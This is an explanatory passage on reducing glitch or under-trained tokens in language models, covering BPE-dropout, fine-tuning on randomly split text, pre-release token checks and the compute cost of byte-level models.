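Another option is to vary how words are split during training. A technique called BPE-dropout randomly skips some merges, so the model sees a word sometimes whole and sometimes in pieces. The words " practitioner" and " practitioners" appear in 24,588 OpenWebText files, so they occur at least that many times. If random splitting exposed " practition" in 1% of those occurrences, the fragment would occur about 246 times instead of 13. The technique makes training sequences longer, and it doesn't help with strings that never appear in the text. According to Zheng and colleagues,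 DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks, which would not help with a string like " Nameeee".

Varied splits help less when they are introduced late, during fine-tuning. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, with up to 30 differently split copies of each. Across all their test languages, accuracy on randomly split questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but accuracy on normally split questions rose about as much, from 78.3% to 81.8%. The relative loss from random splitting therefore barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. Training on 30 identical copies of each question raised accuracy on randomly split questions to 73.7%, so the variety itself added only about one point.

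Checking the vectors before release takes little compute. For a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, Land and Bartolo's method ranks all the tokens within seconds, then tests roughly 2,600 of them by prompting the model. In OLMo, this search missed about 8% of the tokens that failed repetition. By this stage, developers also can't change the vocabulary without retraining, but they could still add replacements like GlitchPatch's or train the model further on text that contains the bad tokens.

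Byte-level models avoid merged tokens. Their text vocabulary has only 256 entries, and the few that valid text never uses do no harm. However, their sequences are much longer. A merged token covers about four bytes of typical English, so the same text takes about four times as many positions. Standard attention compares positions in pairs, so it makes about 16 times as many comparisons. Byte-level designs often group bytes inside the network to reduce this computation. That is a lot of extra work if the only aim is to eliminate a few hundred bad tokens, so developers are more likely to adopt such a design for other reasons, such as better handling of spelling or of languages that current tokenizers split badly.
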